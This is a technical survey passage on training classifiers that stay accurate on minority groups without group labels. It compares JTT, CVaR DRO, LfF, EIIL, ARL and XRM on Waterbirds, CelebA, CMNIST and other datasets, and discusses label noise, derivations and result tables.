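For example, a landbird on land with a loss of 0.05 under $f_B$ and 0.5 under $f_D$ gets a weight of 0.09. A landbird on water with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75. The weights change at every step because both models do.

Nam and colleagues tested LfF on their version of coloured digits, in which 99.5% of training images had the expected colour. LfF reached 63.4% accuracy on unbiased test images, compared with 35.3% for ERM and 59.7% for GroupDRO, which used the colour labels.

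CVaR DRO has no second model. It minimizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{q} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;:\; q_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i q_i = 1,\; q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n} \right\}$$

The cap on $q_i$ prevents all the weight from going to one example, so the maximum is reached by spreading it evenly over the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest loss. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average over these examples. The CVaR DRO objective is therefore an upper bound on the worst-group loss, and computing it requires no group labels. Which examples have the highest loss depends on the current model, so the algorithm reselects them at every step.

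### Results on the four standard datasets

Liu and colleagues compared these methods with ERM and with GroupDRO, which uses the training group labels. They tuned every method, including ERM, for worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which is one reason ERM does better here than in some other papers. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
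|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| LfF | 78.0% (91.2%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 58.8% (92.5%) |
| JTT | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and GroupDRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic comments in CivilComments does about as well as GroupDRO, which makes JTT's 95% there less impressive. JTT's average accuracy is between 1.5 points (CivilComments) and 7.6 points (CelebA) below the highest for each dataset, with a mean shortfall of 4.2 points over the four datasets.

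Later papers give similar figures for JTT. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA.

### Why a fixed error set works better

JTT and CVaR DRO both concentrate on high-loss examples, but JTT selects them once, while CVaR DRO reselects them throughout training. The methods also differ in other ways, such as how they treat the remaining examples, which JTT keeps at normal weight and CVaR DRO ignores. To isolate the effect of reselection, Liu and colleagues ran JTT on Waterbirds and replaced the error set every $K$ epochs with the final model's current errors, retuning all settings for each $K$.

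| Epochs between updates ($K$) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Frequent updates to the error set reduce the standard 86.7% by 10 to 15 points, while rare ones do no harm. This is likely because waterbirds on land drop out of a recomputed set once the final model classifies them correctly, and the model can then go back to relying on the background. A fixed set keeps the errors from when the model was most biased.

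The examples that CVaR DRO selects fit this explanation. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of its high-loss examples during training, compared with a steady 19% of JTT's error set. At some points CVaR DRO gave weight to as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ was 0.00852, equal to the share of blond men in the training data, but CVaR DRO selected only 13% of the blond men.

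Training this way is also unstable. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that the standard deviation of worst-group test accuracy across epochs on CelebA was 21.5 points for CVaR DRO and 8.6 for ERM.

### Mislabelled examples

The main objection to all of these methods is that an example can have a high loss because its label is wrong. Suppose someone flips 20% of the labels in Waterbirds at random, and the reference model still predicts from the background. Its errors are then 911 mislabelled birds on their usual background and 192 correctly labelled birds on the unusual one, so 83% of the error set is mislabelled. With any $\lambda$ above 4, the 911 wrong labels outweigh the 3,644 correct labels among birds on their usual background, and the second model learns to classify a bird on land as a waterbird.

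In practice, label noise does seem to hurt methods that upweight a first model's errors. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in Waterbirds. JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 84.6% without flips to 56.5%, 6.0% and 2.7%, while ERM stayed between 62% and 65% throughout. JTT's average accuracy fell to 13.5% with 20% noise, far below chance. LfF held up on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it fell from 78.8% to 8.0% with only 10% noise.

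*Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) found that JTT also does poorly on MultiNLI, even at a low noise rate.

How much label noise hurts JTT depends on where the noise comes from. A quarter of the labels in CMNIST are wrong by design, but *Optimal Transport Reweighting* still reports 67.3% worst-group accuracy for JTT, compared with 73.1% for GroupDRO. The colours in CMNIST follow the noisy label, so examples whose colour and label disagree are mislabelled no more often than the rest. In Waterbirds the background follows the true bird type, so flipping the label of an ordinary image makes it look like a minority example.

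**Removing outliers.** Zhai and colleagues drop the examples with the highest loss before they compute CVaR. In each batch of $n$ examples, their method DORO sorts the losses, discards the top fraction $\epsilon$, and takes a training step on

$$\min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha\,(n - \lfloor \epsilon n \rfloor)} \sum_{j > \lfloor \epsilon n \rfloor} \left(\ell_{(j)} - \eta\right)_+ \right\}$$

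where $\ell_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest loss and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. This is the CVaR of the remaining examples, with $\eta$ as the threshold above which a loss counts. On CelebA, over 16 overlapping groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% with CVaR DRO to 72.2%. On CivilComments it rose from 63.9% to 68.0%.

DORO works only if mislabelled examples have higher losses than minority examples. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) points out that this assumption can easily be false. In Waterbirds, the 1% of images with the highest losses amounts to 48 images, so trimming them could remove most of the 56 waterbirds on land.

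Their own method, GraSP, looks at the gradient of each example's loss, meaning the direction in which that example would move the model. For a logistic regression with weights $w$ and intercept $b$, the gradient is

$$\left(\sigma(w^\top x + b) - y\right) \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

where $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$ is the predicted probability of class 1. Examples that the model gets right have gradients close to zero. Misclassified ones keep roughly their position in feature space, so a minority group forms a cluster of its own, and a mislabelled example tends to sit alone. GraSP clusters the gradients within each class, throws away isolated points, and runs GroupDRO on the clusters.

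The evidence for GraSP is mixed. Flipping 5% of the labels in a small synthetic dataset left its worst-group accuracy at 80.0% but lowered ERM's from 66.7% to 53.3%. On clean Waterbirds, GraSP's worst-group accuracy was 68.5%, below GEORGE's 75.2%. For Waterbirds with added outliers, Zeng and colleagues report 68.0% worst-group accuracy and 90.0% average accuracy. They report the same two figures for CivilComments, so one of the results may be a copying error.

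**Using uncertainty.** Oh and colleagues upweight examples according to the entropy of the reference model's prediction instead of its errors. Entropy is high when the model is unsure, and it doesn't involve the label, so a flipped label can't raise it directly. They prove for a simple linear model that high-loss examples are more likely than average to be mislabelled, while the most uncertain examples are not.

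A neural network can still memorize wrong labels and become overconfident. To prevent this, Oh and colleagues train the reference model with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, penalize confident predictions, and average several snapshots of the model. Their method, END, scored 82.8% on clean Waterbirds, slightly below JTT, and 81.8% with 30% noise.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that with noisy labels, JTT mainly upweights the mislabelled examples and then memorizes them. It proposes upweighting only sets of examples that a simple function of the input can pick out. Such a function can pick out birds on water but not random label errors.

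*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) uses the labels of similar examples to correct suspicious labels, then refits the last layer. The method fails if the errors are concentrated in the minority groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5% when *Optimal Transport Reweighting* raised the share of flipped labels in those groups from 10% to 60%.

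POTER, the method of *Optimal Transport Reweighting*, still reached 78.3%. It gives weight to training examples that resemble minority examples of the same class in a group-labelled validation set. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" does not resemble the validation images of waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with randomly flipped training labels. AFR (automatic feature reweighting) uses loss-based weights to refit only the last layer.

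| Method | Source | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Oh and colleagues | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| JTT | Oh and colleagues | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| END | Oh and colleagues | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| GroupDRO, true groups | *Optimal Transport Reweighting* | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | *Optimal Transport Reweighting* | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
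| Nearest-neighbour correction | *Optimal Transport Reweighting* | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | *Optimal Transport Reweighting* | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Label noise hurts GroupDRO badly even with the true groups, so inferring the groups perfectly would not protect a second stage that upweights high-loss examples. POTER, the most robust method in the table, relies on a validation set that people have labelled correctly. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also gives mislabelled minority examples almost no weight, but it needs a group-labelled set. Much of this protection therefore still comes from human knowledge, supplied through the validation data instead of the training data.

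### Examples that are merely hard

A correctly labelled example can also have a high loss because it is blurred or unusual. *Mind the Tail* (2026) tests what such examples contribute by training on selected subsets of Waterbirds. Choosing images at random gave 52.3% worst-group accuracy, and a better mix of groups raised it to 63.7%. With the same mix, picking the most difficult images removed the whole gain, giving 52.2%, while picking easy ones gave 64.0%.

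This is a problem for methods that rank examples by loss within a group, but less so for JTT, which keeps all the data and gives every example in its error set the same weight. When Liu and colleagues replaced each example in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. JTT seems to work because it changes the mix of groups, and the difficulty of the examples adds little.

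### Refitting only the last layer

Recent variants keep the idea of learning from a biased model's errors but avoid the second full training run. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, refit the last layer twice. In the first round, the model produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes, and its uncertainty is

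$$u(x) = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k(x) + 1)}$$

In the second round, correctly classified examples have weight 1 and misclassified ones have weight $u(x)$. Since $u(x)$ never exceeds 1, an error counts at most as much as a correct answer by this formula, although Ye and colleagues describe it as upweighting errors in proportion to uncertainty. With two classes and total evidence of 18, a confident error has a weight of 0.1. This weighting is close to the opposite of JTT's, and much of the improvement probably comes from the class-balanced sampling in the same step.

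The results are still good. The table compares worst-group accuracies from Ye and colleagues. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays grouped by diagnosis, race and gender.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% | 22.0% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 60.4% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 72.4% |
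| Evidential Alignment | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 80.2% | 73.6% |
| DFR, with group labels | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.8% | 81.8% | 72.7% |

Evidential Alignment needs no group labels, even for choosing hyperparameters, which it does using worst-class accuracy. However, it trains on half of the validation set, while JTT trains only on the training set. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced by background, so Evidential Alignment refits on data in which the background no longer predicts the label. The CelebA validation set is not balanced in this way, and the gain over JTT there is 3.3 points.

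*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) similarly concludes that AFR and refitting on class-balanced data help mainly because they make the groups in the held-out data more equal in size, without using group labels.

Refitting the last layer also depends on the network having learned useful features. On CMNIST, *Optimal Transport Reweighting* lists AFR at 53.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 67.3% for JTT. DFR reaches only 59.8%, even with group labels for the training data. If a network has learned mostly colour, its last layer probably receives too little information about shape, whereas a second full training run can still learn shape.

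## Searching for the split that most breaks invariance

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, also starts from a biased reference model, but uses it to find environments rather than to choose examples to upweight. While IRM looks for a model that satisfies the invariance condition in all of the given environments, EIIL keeps the reference model fixed and looks for the two environments in which it violates that condition most. If the reference model relies on a spurious feature, that feature's relation to the label should differ sharply between the two environments, and a second model trained on them should learn not to use it.

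### How the search works

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ on the pooled data, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to environment 1, starting from a random value. Its probability of belonging to environment 2 is $1 - q_i$.
3. Adjust all the $q_i$ by gradient steps to make the invariance penalty of the frozen model as large as possible.
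4. Draw an environment for each example using its final probability.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the resulting split, with IRM, GroupDRO or another method that needs environment labels.

Fractional assignments turn a search over all possible splits into a smooth optimization problem. The loss in environment $e$ becomes a weighted sum over all $N$ training examples, and the search maximizes the gradient term of IRMv1:

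$$\tilde R^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \tilde R^e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi, q) \right\|$$

Here $q_i(1) = q_i$ and $q_i(2) = 1 - q_i$. The sum is divided by the size of the whole dataset rather than the size of the environment, so an environment with only a few extreme examples gets a low score.

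The search has one parameter per training example and needs only the reference model's fixed outputs, so it adds little to the training time of a large network. On Waterbirds, the reference model and the search together added 0.4% to GroupDRO's 4.7 hours. On CMNIST, where the networks are tiny, ten runs took 6.6 minutes with EIIL and 2.2 minutes with IRM.

Creager and colleagues also tried alternately updating the split and the new model, but this did not improve the results. Alternating is also difficult because the model would have to stay invariant across every split found along the way. Liu and colleagues similarly found that JTT does worse when its error set changes often.

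### The search on coloured digits

In the pooled CMNIST data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. An ERM model learns mostly colour, so suppose the reference model uses colour alone. EIIL should then separate the images whose colour agrees with the label from those whose colour does not.

| Environment | Share of the data | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
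|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees | 85% | 100% | 75% |
| Colour disagrees | 15% | 0% | 75% |

Shape agrees with the label in 75% of each row because its errors are independent of the errors in colour. Shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of the data, or 75% of the first row, and shape alone agrees in 11.25%, or 75% of the second. A model that uses shape satisfies the invariance condition on this split, and one that uses colour violates it as badly as possible.

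The gradient penalty can be worked out by hand. The reference model is 85% confident in the colour, which corresponds to a logit $z$ (its output before conversion to a probability) of +1.73 or −1.73. With the logistic loss and labels 0 and 1, one example contributes

$$g_i = \left(\sigma(z_i) - y_i\right) z_i$$

to the gradient, where $\sigma$ converts a logit to a probability. This is −0.26 when the colour is right and +1.47 when it is wrong. Multiplied by the environments' shares of the data, the gradients are $0.85 \times (-0.26) = -0.22$ and $0.15 \times 1.47 = +0.22$.

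The same formula gives the best split for any two-class reference model. The contribution $g_i$ is negative when the model classifies example $i$ correctly and positive when it does not. A split scores highest when positive and negative contributions don't cancel within an environment, so the best split separates the model's errors from its correct predictions. If the search reaches this optimum, it finds the same error set that JTT uses, and EIIL then differs from JTT mainly in how the second model is trained.

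This also explains why the reference model has to make mistakes. If it classifies every training example correctly, all the contributions are negative, nothing cancels, and every split gets the same score.

### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Creager and colleagues support the method with a proposition about a binary label $y$, a binary spurious feature $z$ and an invariant feature $v$. For a reference model that uses only $z$, the following environments violate the invariance condition as much as possible:

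$$e_1 = \{(v,z,y) : y = z\}, \qquad e_2 = \{(v,z,y) : y \neq z\}$$

Also according to the proposition, a model that uses only $z$ violates the condition more than any other model when the environments differ in how often $y$ agrees with $z$. The proof covers this claim only for the two environments above.

The proof measures the violation by the sufficiency gap, which is the average difference between the environments in the expected label, among examples with the same model score $S(x)$:

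$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\, \mathbb{E}[y \mid S(x), e_1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid S(x), e_2] \,\Big|$$

If the score is $z$ itself, every example with $z = 1$ has label 1 in $e_1$ and label 0 in $e_2$. For $z = 0$, the labels are reversed. The gap is therefore 1, the largest possible value for a binary label.

The guarantee requires a reference model that uses only the spurious feature. When the model uses a mixture of features, EIIL may still find a useful split, but this is not guaranteed. In a small regression task with one set of causes and one set of effects of the target, EIIL recovered the correct coefficients much more accurately than IRM with the true environments (a squared error of 0.15 versus 0.67 on the causal features). Creager and colleagues then varied how much the reference model relied on the effects, and EIIL worked only when the model relied on them heavily.

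If the reference model has learned the right feature, the method is counterproductive. This happened on MCOLOR, where colour is the invariant feature, and on CMNIST when label noise was low enough for ERM to learn shape. Creager (2023) accepts in the doctoral thesis *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* that EIIL offers no "free lunch". EIIL replaces environment labels with the assumption that the reference model will fail under the expected change in the data.

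To check that assumption, Creager and colleagues suggest using validation data with the kind of change expected at test time, and choosing a reference model that does much worse on those data than on the training data. This avoids labeling each training example, but people still have to know what kind of change to expect and collect data that show it.

### The binned shortcut and its flaw

The gradient search converges slowly on large datasets, so Creager and colleagues also propose a shortcut. It sorts the examples into bins $b$ with similar reference-model outputs, and scores a split by how much the labels differ between environments within each bin:

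$$\Delta\text{EIC} \approx \sum_b \Big( \sum_i s_{ib}\, y_i\, q_i(e_1) - \sum_i s_{ib}\, y_i\, q_i(e_2) \Big)^2$$

Here $s_{ib}$ is 1 if example $i$ is in bin $b$ and 0 otherwise, and the labels are +1 and −1. The score is highest when each bin's positive examples are all in one environment and its negative examples are all in the other. They therefore suggest putting every positive example in environment 1 and every negative example in environment 2.

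This rule is flawed because it splits the data by label alone and ignores the reference model's bins. In CMNIST, it still gets the same score as the split by colour agreement. The colour model has two bins, red and green. Within each bin, both rules separate the same images, and they differ only in which environment the red images of each label go to. Swapping the environments in the red bin only changes the sign of the difference between them, so the squared difference stays the same.

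| Split of CMNIST | Binned score | Gradients in the two environments | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By whether colour agrees with the label | Maximum | −0.22 and +0.22 | 100% and 0% | 75% and 75% |
| By the label | Maximum | 0 and 0 | 85% and 85% | 75% and 75% |

The gradient form distinguishes the two splits. When the data are split by label, each environment contains 85% images with the right colour and 15% with the wrong one, and $0.85 \times (-0.26) + 0.15 \times 1.47 = 0$. IRMv1 would therefore not penalise the colour model on this split, and training would give much the same result as ERM. Like the binned score, the sufficiency gap in Proposition 1 does not distinguish the splits, because it is 1 for both. The proposition shows that the colour-agreement split is one of the worst cases for the colour model, but not that it is the only one.

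Creager and colleagues give a proof that the split by label also maximizes the gradient penalty, but the calculation above contradicts this result. Their proof replaces the square of a sum over bins with a sum of squares. In the environment of positive examples, the two bins contribute about −0.11 and +0.11 to the gradient. These cancel when added, but not if each is squared first.

The flaw did not affect their CMNIST result. The ERM reference model was so confident there that only two bins contained any images, and the shortcut they ran just separated errors from correct predictions. It reached 69.0% test accuracy, about the same as the gradient search. For CivilComments, they separated the errors directly.

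### Published results

The table shows the main results of Creager and colleagues, measured by test accuracy for CMNIST and Adult-Confounded and by worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (GroupDRO) |
| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (GroupDRO) |
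| Adult-Confounded | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported |

On CMNIST, EIIL beat IRM even though IRM had the true environment labels. This is probably because colour predicts the label similarly well in the two supplied environments, with 80% accuracy in one and 90% in the other. A colour model's sufficiency gap is 0.1 between these environments and 1 between the inferred ones. Its IRMv1 penalty is about 0.015 with the supplied environments and 2.24 with the inferred ones, roughly 150 times as much. True environment labels record where the data came from, which is not necessarily the most informative way to divide it.

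However, the advantage in accuracy is small. The standard deviation over ten runs was 2.7 points for EIIL and 2.3 for IRM, and EIIL led by only 0.8 points in later experiments by Lin and colleagues. A model that could not use colour, because it was trained on grey images, reached 72.6%, so EIIL did not completely remove the influence of colour.

The IRM hyperparameters also matter. Creager and colleagues reused those of Arjovsky and colleagues without further tuning. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* found that, with a squared loss on CMNIST, choosing among IRMv1 models by their loss in the training environments would pick one that does worse at test than a constant prediction. Anyone using IRM with an inferred split has the same problem choosing a model.

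Other methods without environment labels did much worse on CMNIST. GEORGE reached 12.8%, and LfF reached 30.6% when its biased model used almost ordinary cross-entropy. With its default setting, LfF scored 90.0% at test, well above the 75% that any shape rule can reach. Its training accuracy was only 15.0%, so it had learned to predict the opposite of the label that colour indicated in training. That rule does well on the test set because the colours are reversed there, but it is no more invariant than the colour rule.

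On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, from 97.3% to 96.9%. Most landbirds on water and waterbirds on land ended up in the same inferred environment. The reference model had trained for only one epoch, and training it longer gave worse results, as with JTT.

The second stage used GroupDRO with settings that Sagawa and colleagues had chosen on validation data less skewed than the training data, so some knowledge of the groups entered through the settings. JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds is higher, but the ERM baseline in that comparison was also higher, at 72.6%.

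EIIL's gain on CivilComments has little to do with finding environments. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model by the final model's worst-group validation accuracy, and this selected a classifier that gives every comment the same label. It misclassifies every comment of the other class, so the inferred split separated toxic from non-toxic comments. A split by label is useless for IRM, but GroupDRO can use it to protect whichever class has the higher loss. The result fits the finding that balancing the two classes is enough to do well on CivilComments.

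**Adult-Confounded.** The Adult dataset contains 48,842 US census records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. Creager and colleagues resampled it so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women in the training data have high incomes, and reversed these figures in the test data. A model that uses only sex would be 94% accurate in training and 6% accurate at test.

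They also removed parts of EIIL to see which ones mattered. These runs are separate from those in the table above, so the figure for full EIIL differs slightly.

| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| IRM with random environments | 17.6% |
| EIIL without the invariance penalty | 69.2% |
| Full EIIL | 79.8% |

The split gives most of the gain even without the penalty. IRM counts the average loss of each environment equally, so each example in the smaller environment gets more weight. In the CMNIST example, this would give the 15% of images with the wrong colour as much total weight as the other 85%. Colour would then agree with the label for half of the total weight and shape for 75%, so ordinary weighted training would already rely more on shape. The penalty added another 10.6 points on Adult-Confounded, but much of EIIL's effect there comes from reweighting examples, as JTT does.

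These accuracies are optimistic because Creager and colleagues tried 20 settings for each method and kept the one with the best test accuracy. Every method had this advantage, but nobody could choose settings this way in a real application.

Later work has changed both stages of the method. Creager describes a follow-up by Ahmed and colleagues (2021), who kept the inferred environments but replaced the IRMv1 penalty with one that matches the average predictions for each class across environments. This change worked well on a task similar to Waterbirds. Mishra and Liu (2022) repeat the whole procedure several times, using each new model to find the next split. Creager had tried a simpler form of this repetition early on and found it unstable.

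### The link to fairness without demographic labels

EIIL grew out of research on a similar problem in fairness, where a model should work well for every demographic group but the data don't include group labels. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, point to US lending rules, which require lenders to treat groups fairly but generally forbid them to ask applicants about race or sex.

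When the environments are demographic groups and the representation is a single risk score, the invariance condition matches group sufficiency from fairness research. It requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome in every group. For example, if 70% of the men with a certain score repay a loan, 70% of the women with that score should too. EIIL can be read as searching for the two groups whose average outcomes at the same score differ most, then training the model to reduce that difference.

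Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the method of Lahoti and colleagues, has a different aim, which is to maximize performance for the group where the model does worst. It trains a classifier $h_\theta$ together with a second model $f_\phi$, the adversary, which gives more weight to the regions of the data where the classifier has a high loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_\phi(x_i, y_i)\, \ell(h_\theta(x_i), y_i), \qquad \lambda_\phi(x_i, y_i) = 1 + n\, \frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_{j} f_\phi(x_j, y_j)}$$

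The adversary's output is between 0 and 1, and the added 1 keeps every example in training. Lahoti and colleagues used a linear adversary, which can upweight only groups that a simple function of the input and label can identify, which they call computationally identifiable. This restriction is meant to keep the adversary from upweighting isolated outliers, as CVaR DRO tends to do. EIIL has no such restriction, because each example has its own $q_i$. Its assignments can also depend directly on the label, which violates a condition that Lin and colleagues require for ZIN's guarantees.

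Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three datasets and measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They tuned every setting for overall AUC, without using group labels.

| Dataset | Task | Worst-group AUC, ERM | Worst-group AUC, ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income | 0.867 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 0.674 | 0.658 |

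ARL's gains are small, and on COMPAS it does slightly worse than ERM. Lahoti and colleagues suggest this is because the COMPAS labels are noisy and its groups are hard to identify from the other data. When they randomly flipped labels in Adult, ARL got worse there too. A linear model could predict race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult. Accuracy is a crude measure of how identifiable the groups are, though, because always guessing the largest group would score 90% if that group made up 90% of the data.

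ARL did much worse than EIIL in tests by Creager and colleagues, scoring 20.7% on CMNIST and 61.3% on Adult-Confounded. Both tests reverse a correlation that holds in training, whereas ARL aims to do well on subgroups of the training distribution. EIIL's predicted probabilities were also better calibrated on Adult-Confounded, meaning closer to the actual rates.

How much the choice of split matters also depends on the data. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, trained their own invariant-learning method on the Adult dataset and found similar accuracy with true and shuffled environments. On a house-price task, where the method infers environments from the year of construction, shuffling that information raised the mean squared error from 0.41 to 0.51.

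## Splitting by mistakes on held-out data

JTT and EIIL have to stop training the reference model before it memorizes the examples that don't fit its pattern, or there are no training errors left to split on. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues found that splitting by training errors led to 79% worst-group accuracy when they stopped the reference model at exactly the right moment, and 68% when they did not.

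Networks memorize minority examples in particular. Bayat and colleagues measure this with self-influence, which is how much probability a model loses on an example's label when that example is missing from the training set:

$$\text{self-influence}(i) = \hat p_{\mathcal{D}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat p_{\mathcal{D} \setminus i}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The first term comes from a model trained on the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the second from a model trained without example $i$. Retraining once per example would take too much compute, so the scores are approximated. On Waterbirds, an ERM model has higher scores for birds on the unusual background than for the rest. Studies of individual neurons are consistent with this. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found critical neurons that strongly affect training performance on minority examples but hardly affect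 it on majority ones. In *FairDropout* (2025), switching off memorizing neurons improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases.

A model cannot use memorization to classify examples it has never trained on. If it relies on the spurious feature, it misclassifies the new examples whose spurious feature disagrees with the label, and a split should isolate these examples. Cross-risk minimization (XRM), by Pezeshki and colleagues, splits the data by such errors.

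### How XRM works

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks, called twins. Each twin trains on its own half of the data and never on the other half.
2. At every training step, get a prediction for each example from the twin that does not train on it.
3. Replace the example's label with that prediction, with a probability that depends on how confident the twin is. Both twins go on training with the changed labels.
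4. After training, compare the twins' predictions with the original labels, and mark every example that at least one twin gets wrong.
5. Form one group for each combination of class and mark, and train a new model on these groups, for example with GroupDRO.

The probability of replacing the label in step 3 is

$$P(\text{replace}) = \left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $p$ is the probability that the twin gives to its preferred class. With two classes this is $2p - 1$, so a twin that is 60% sure replaces the label 20% of the time, and one that is 90% sure does so 80% of the time. Early in training $p$ is close to $1/K$ and few labels change. If the twin agrees with the current label, the replacement has no effect.

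Suppose twin B's half includes an image of a landbird on water, and twin A, which has learned to rely on the background, assigns a 90% probability to "waterbird". The label then has a 20% chance of staying the same at this step, and less than a 1% chance of staying the same through three such steps. If it changes, twin B trains on one more image with a water background and a waterbird label, so its predictions for twin A's half follow the background more closely and change more labels there. Pezeshki and colleagues call this effect an "echo chamber".

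The rule in step 4 marks an example $x$ with original label $y$ as

$$e(x, y) = \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y^a(x) \neq y \;\text{ or }\; \hat y^b(x) \neq y\right]$$

where $\hat y^a$ and $\hat y^b$ are the twins' predictions. One twin may have memorized a given training example, but the other has never trained on it, so the rule counts an error by either. Neither twin trains on the validation data, so the same rule splits those too, and people do not have to label groups in either set.

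The marking rule has to use the original labels. The paper's PyTorch listing appears to overwrite the training labels before passing them to the marking rule. Anyone who reuses the code should keep a copy of the originals, because otherwise most minority examples will look correctly classified.

### Why worse twins give a cleaner split

Holding out data is not enough without the label changes. ERM classifies about 62% of the worst test group of Waterbirds correctly, so Pezeshki and colleagues expect a twin trained with plain ERM to get roughly half of the minority examples right. About 120 of the 240 birds on the unusual background would then stay in the same groups as the 4,555 common images. A twin that used only the background would get all 240 wrong and everything else right. This would give the ideal split, so the twins should have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

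An experiment with composite images shows that the label changes push the twins in this direction. The top half of each image shows a handwritten digit that matches the label in 99% of training images. The bottom half shows an item of clothing or a vehicle, which always determines the label. When Pezeshki and colleagues blanked out the digit, the output of a model trained with XRM became almost constant, so it had relied on the digit alone. An ERM model still used the clothing to some extent. The table shows worst-group accuracy after the second stage.

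| Bottom half | ERM | GroupDRO, XRM groups | GroupDRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 50.7% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| Vehicles | 48.3% | 68.8% | 69.4% |

On Waterbirds, almost all the label changes affected the two smallest groups, and the number of changes levelled off during training. XRM is therefore much less sensitive to the stopping point than JTT. Pezeshki and colleagues also removed the held-out halves and the label changes one at a time, and found that XRM needs both.

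### Choosing settings by counting changed labels

To choose the twins' settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, Pezeshki and colleagues try ten random combinations and keep the one that ends with the most training labels changed from the originals. Each changed label is a confident error on held-out data, so a high count suggests that the twins rely heavily on a shortcut. A network that gives every image the same label would also produce a high count, so the researchers discard any combination in which the twins misclassify a whole class.

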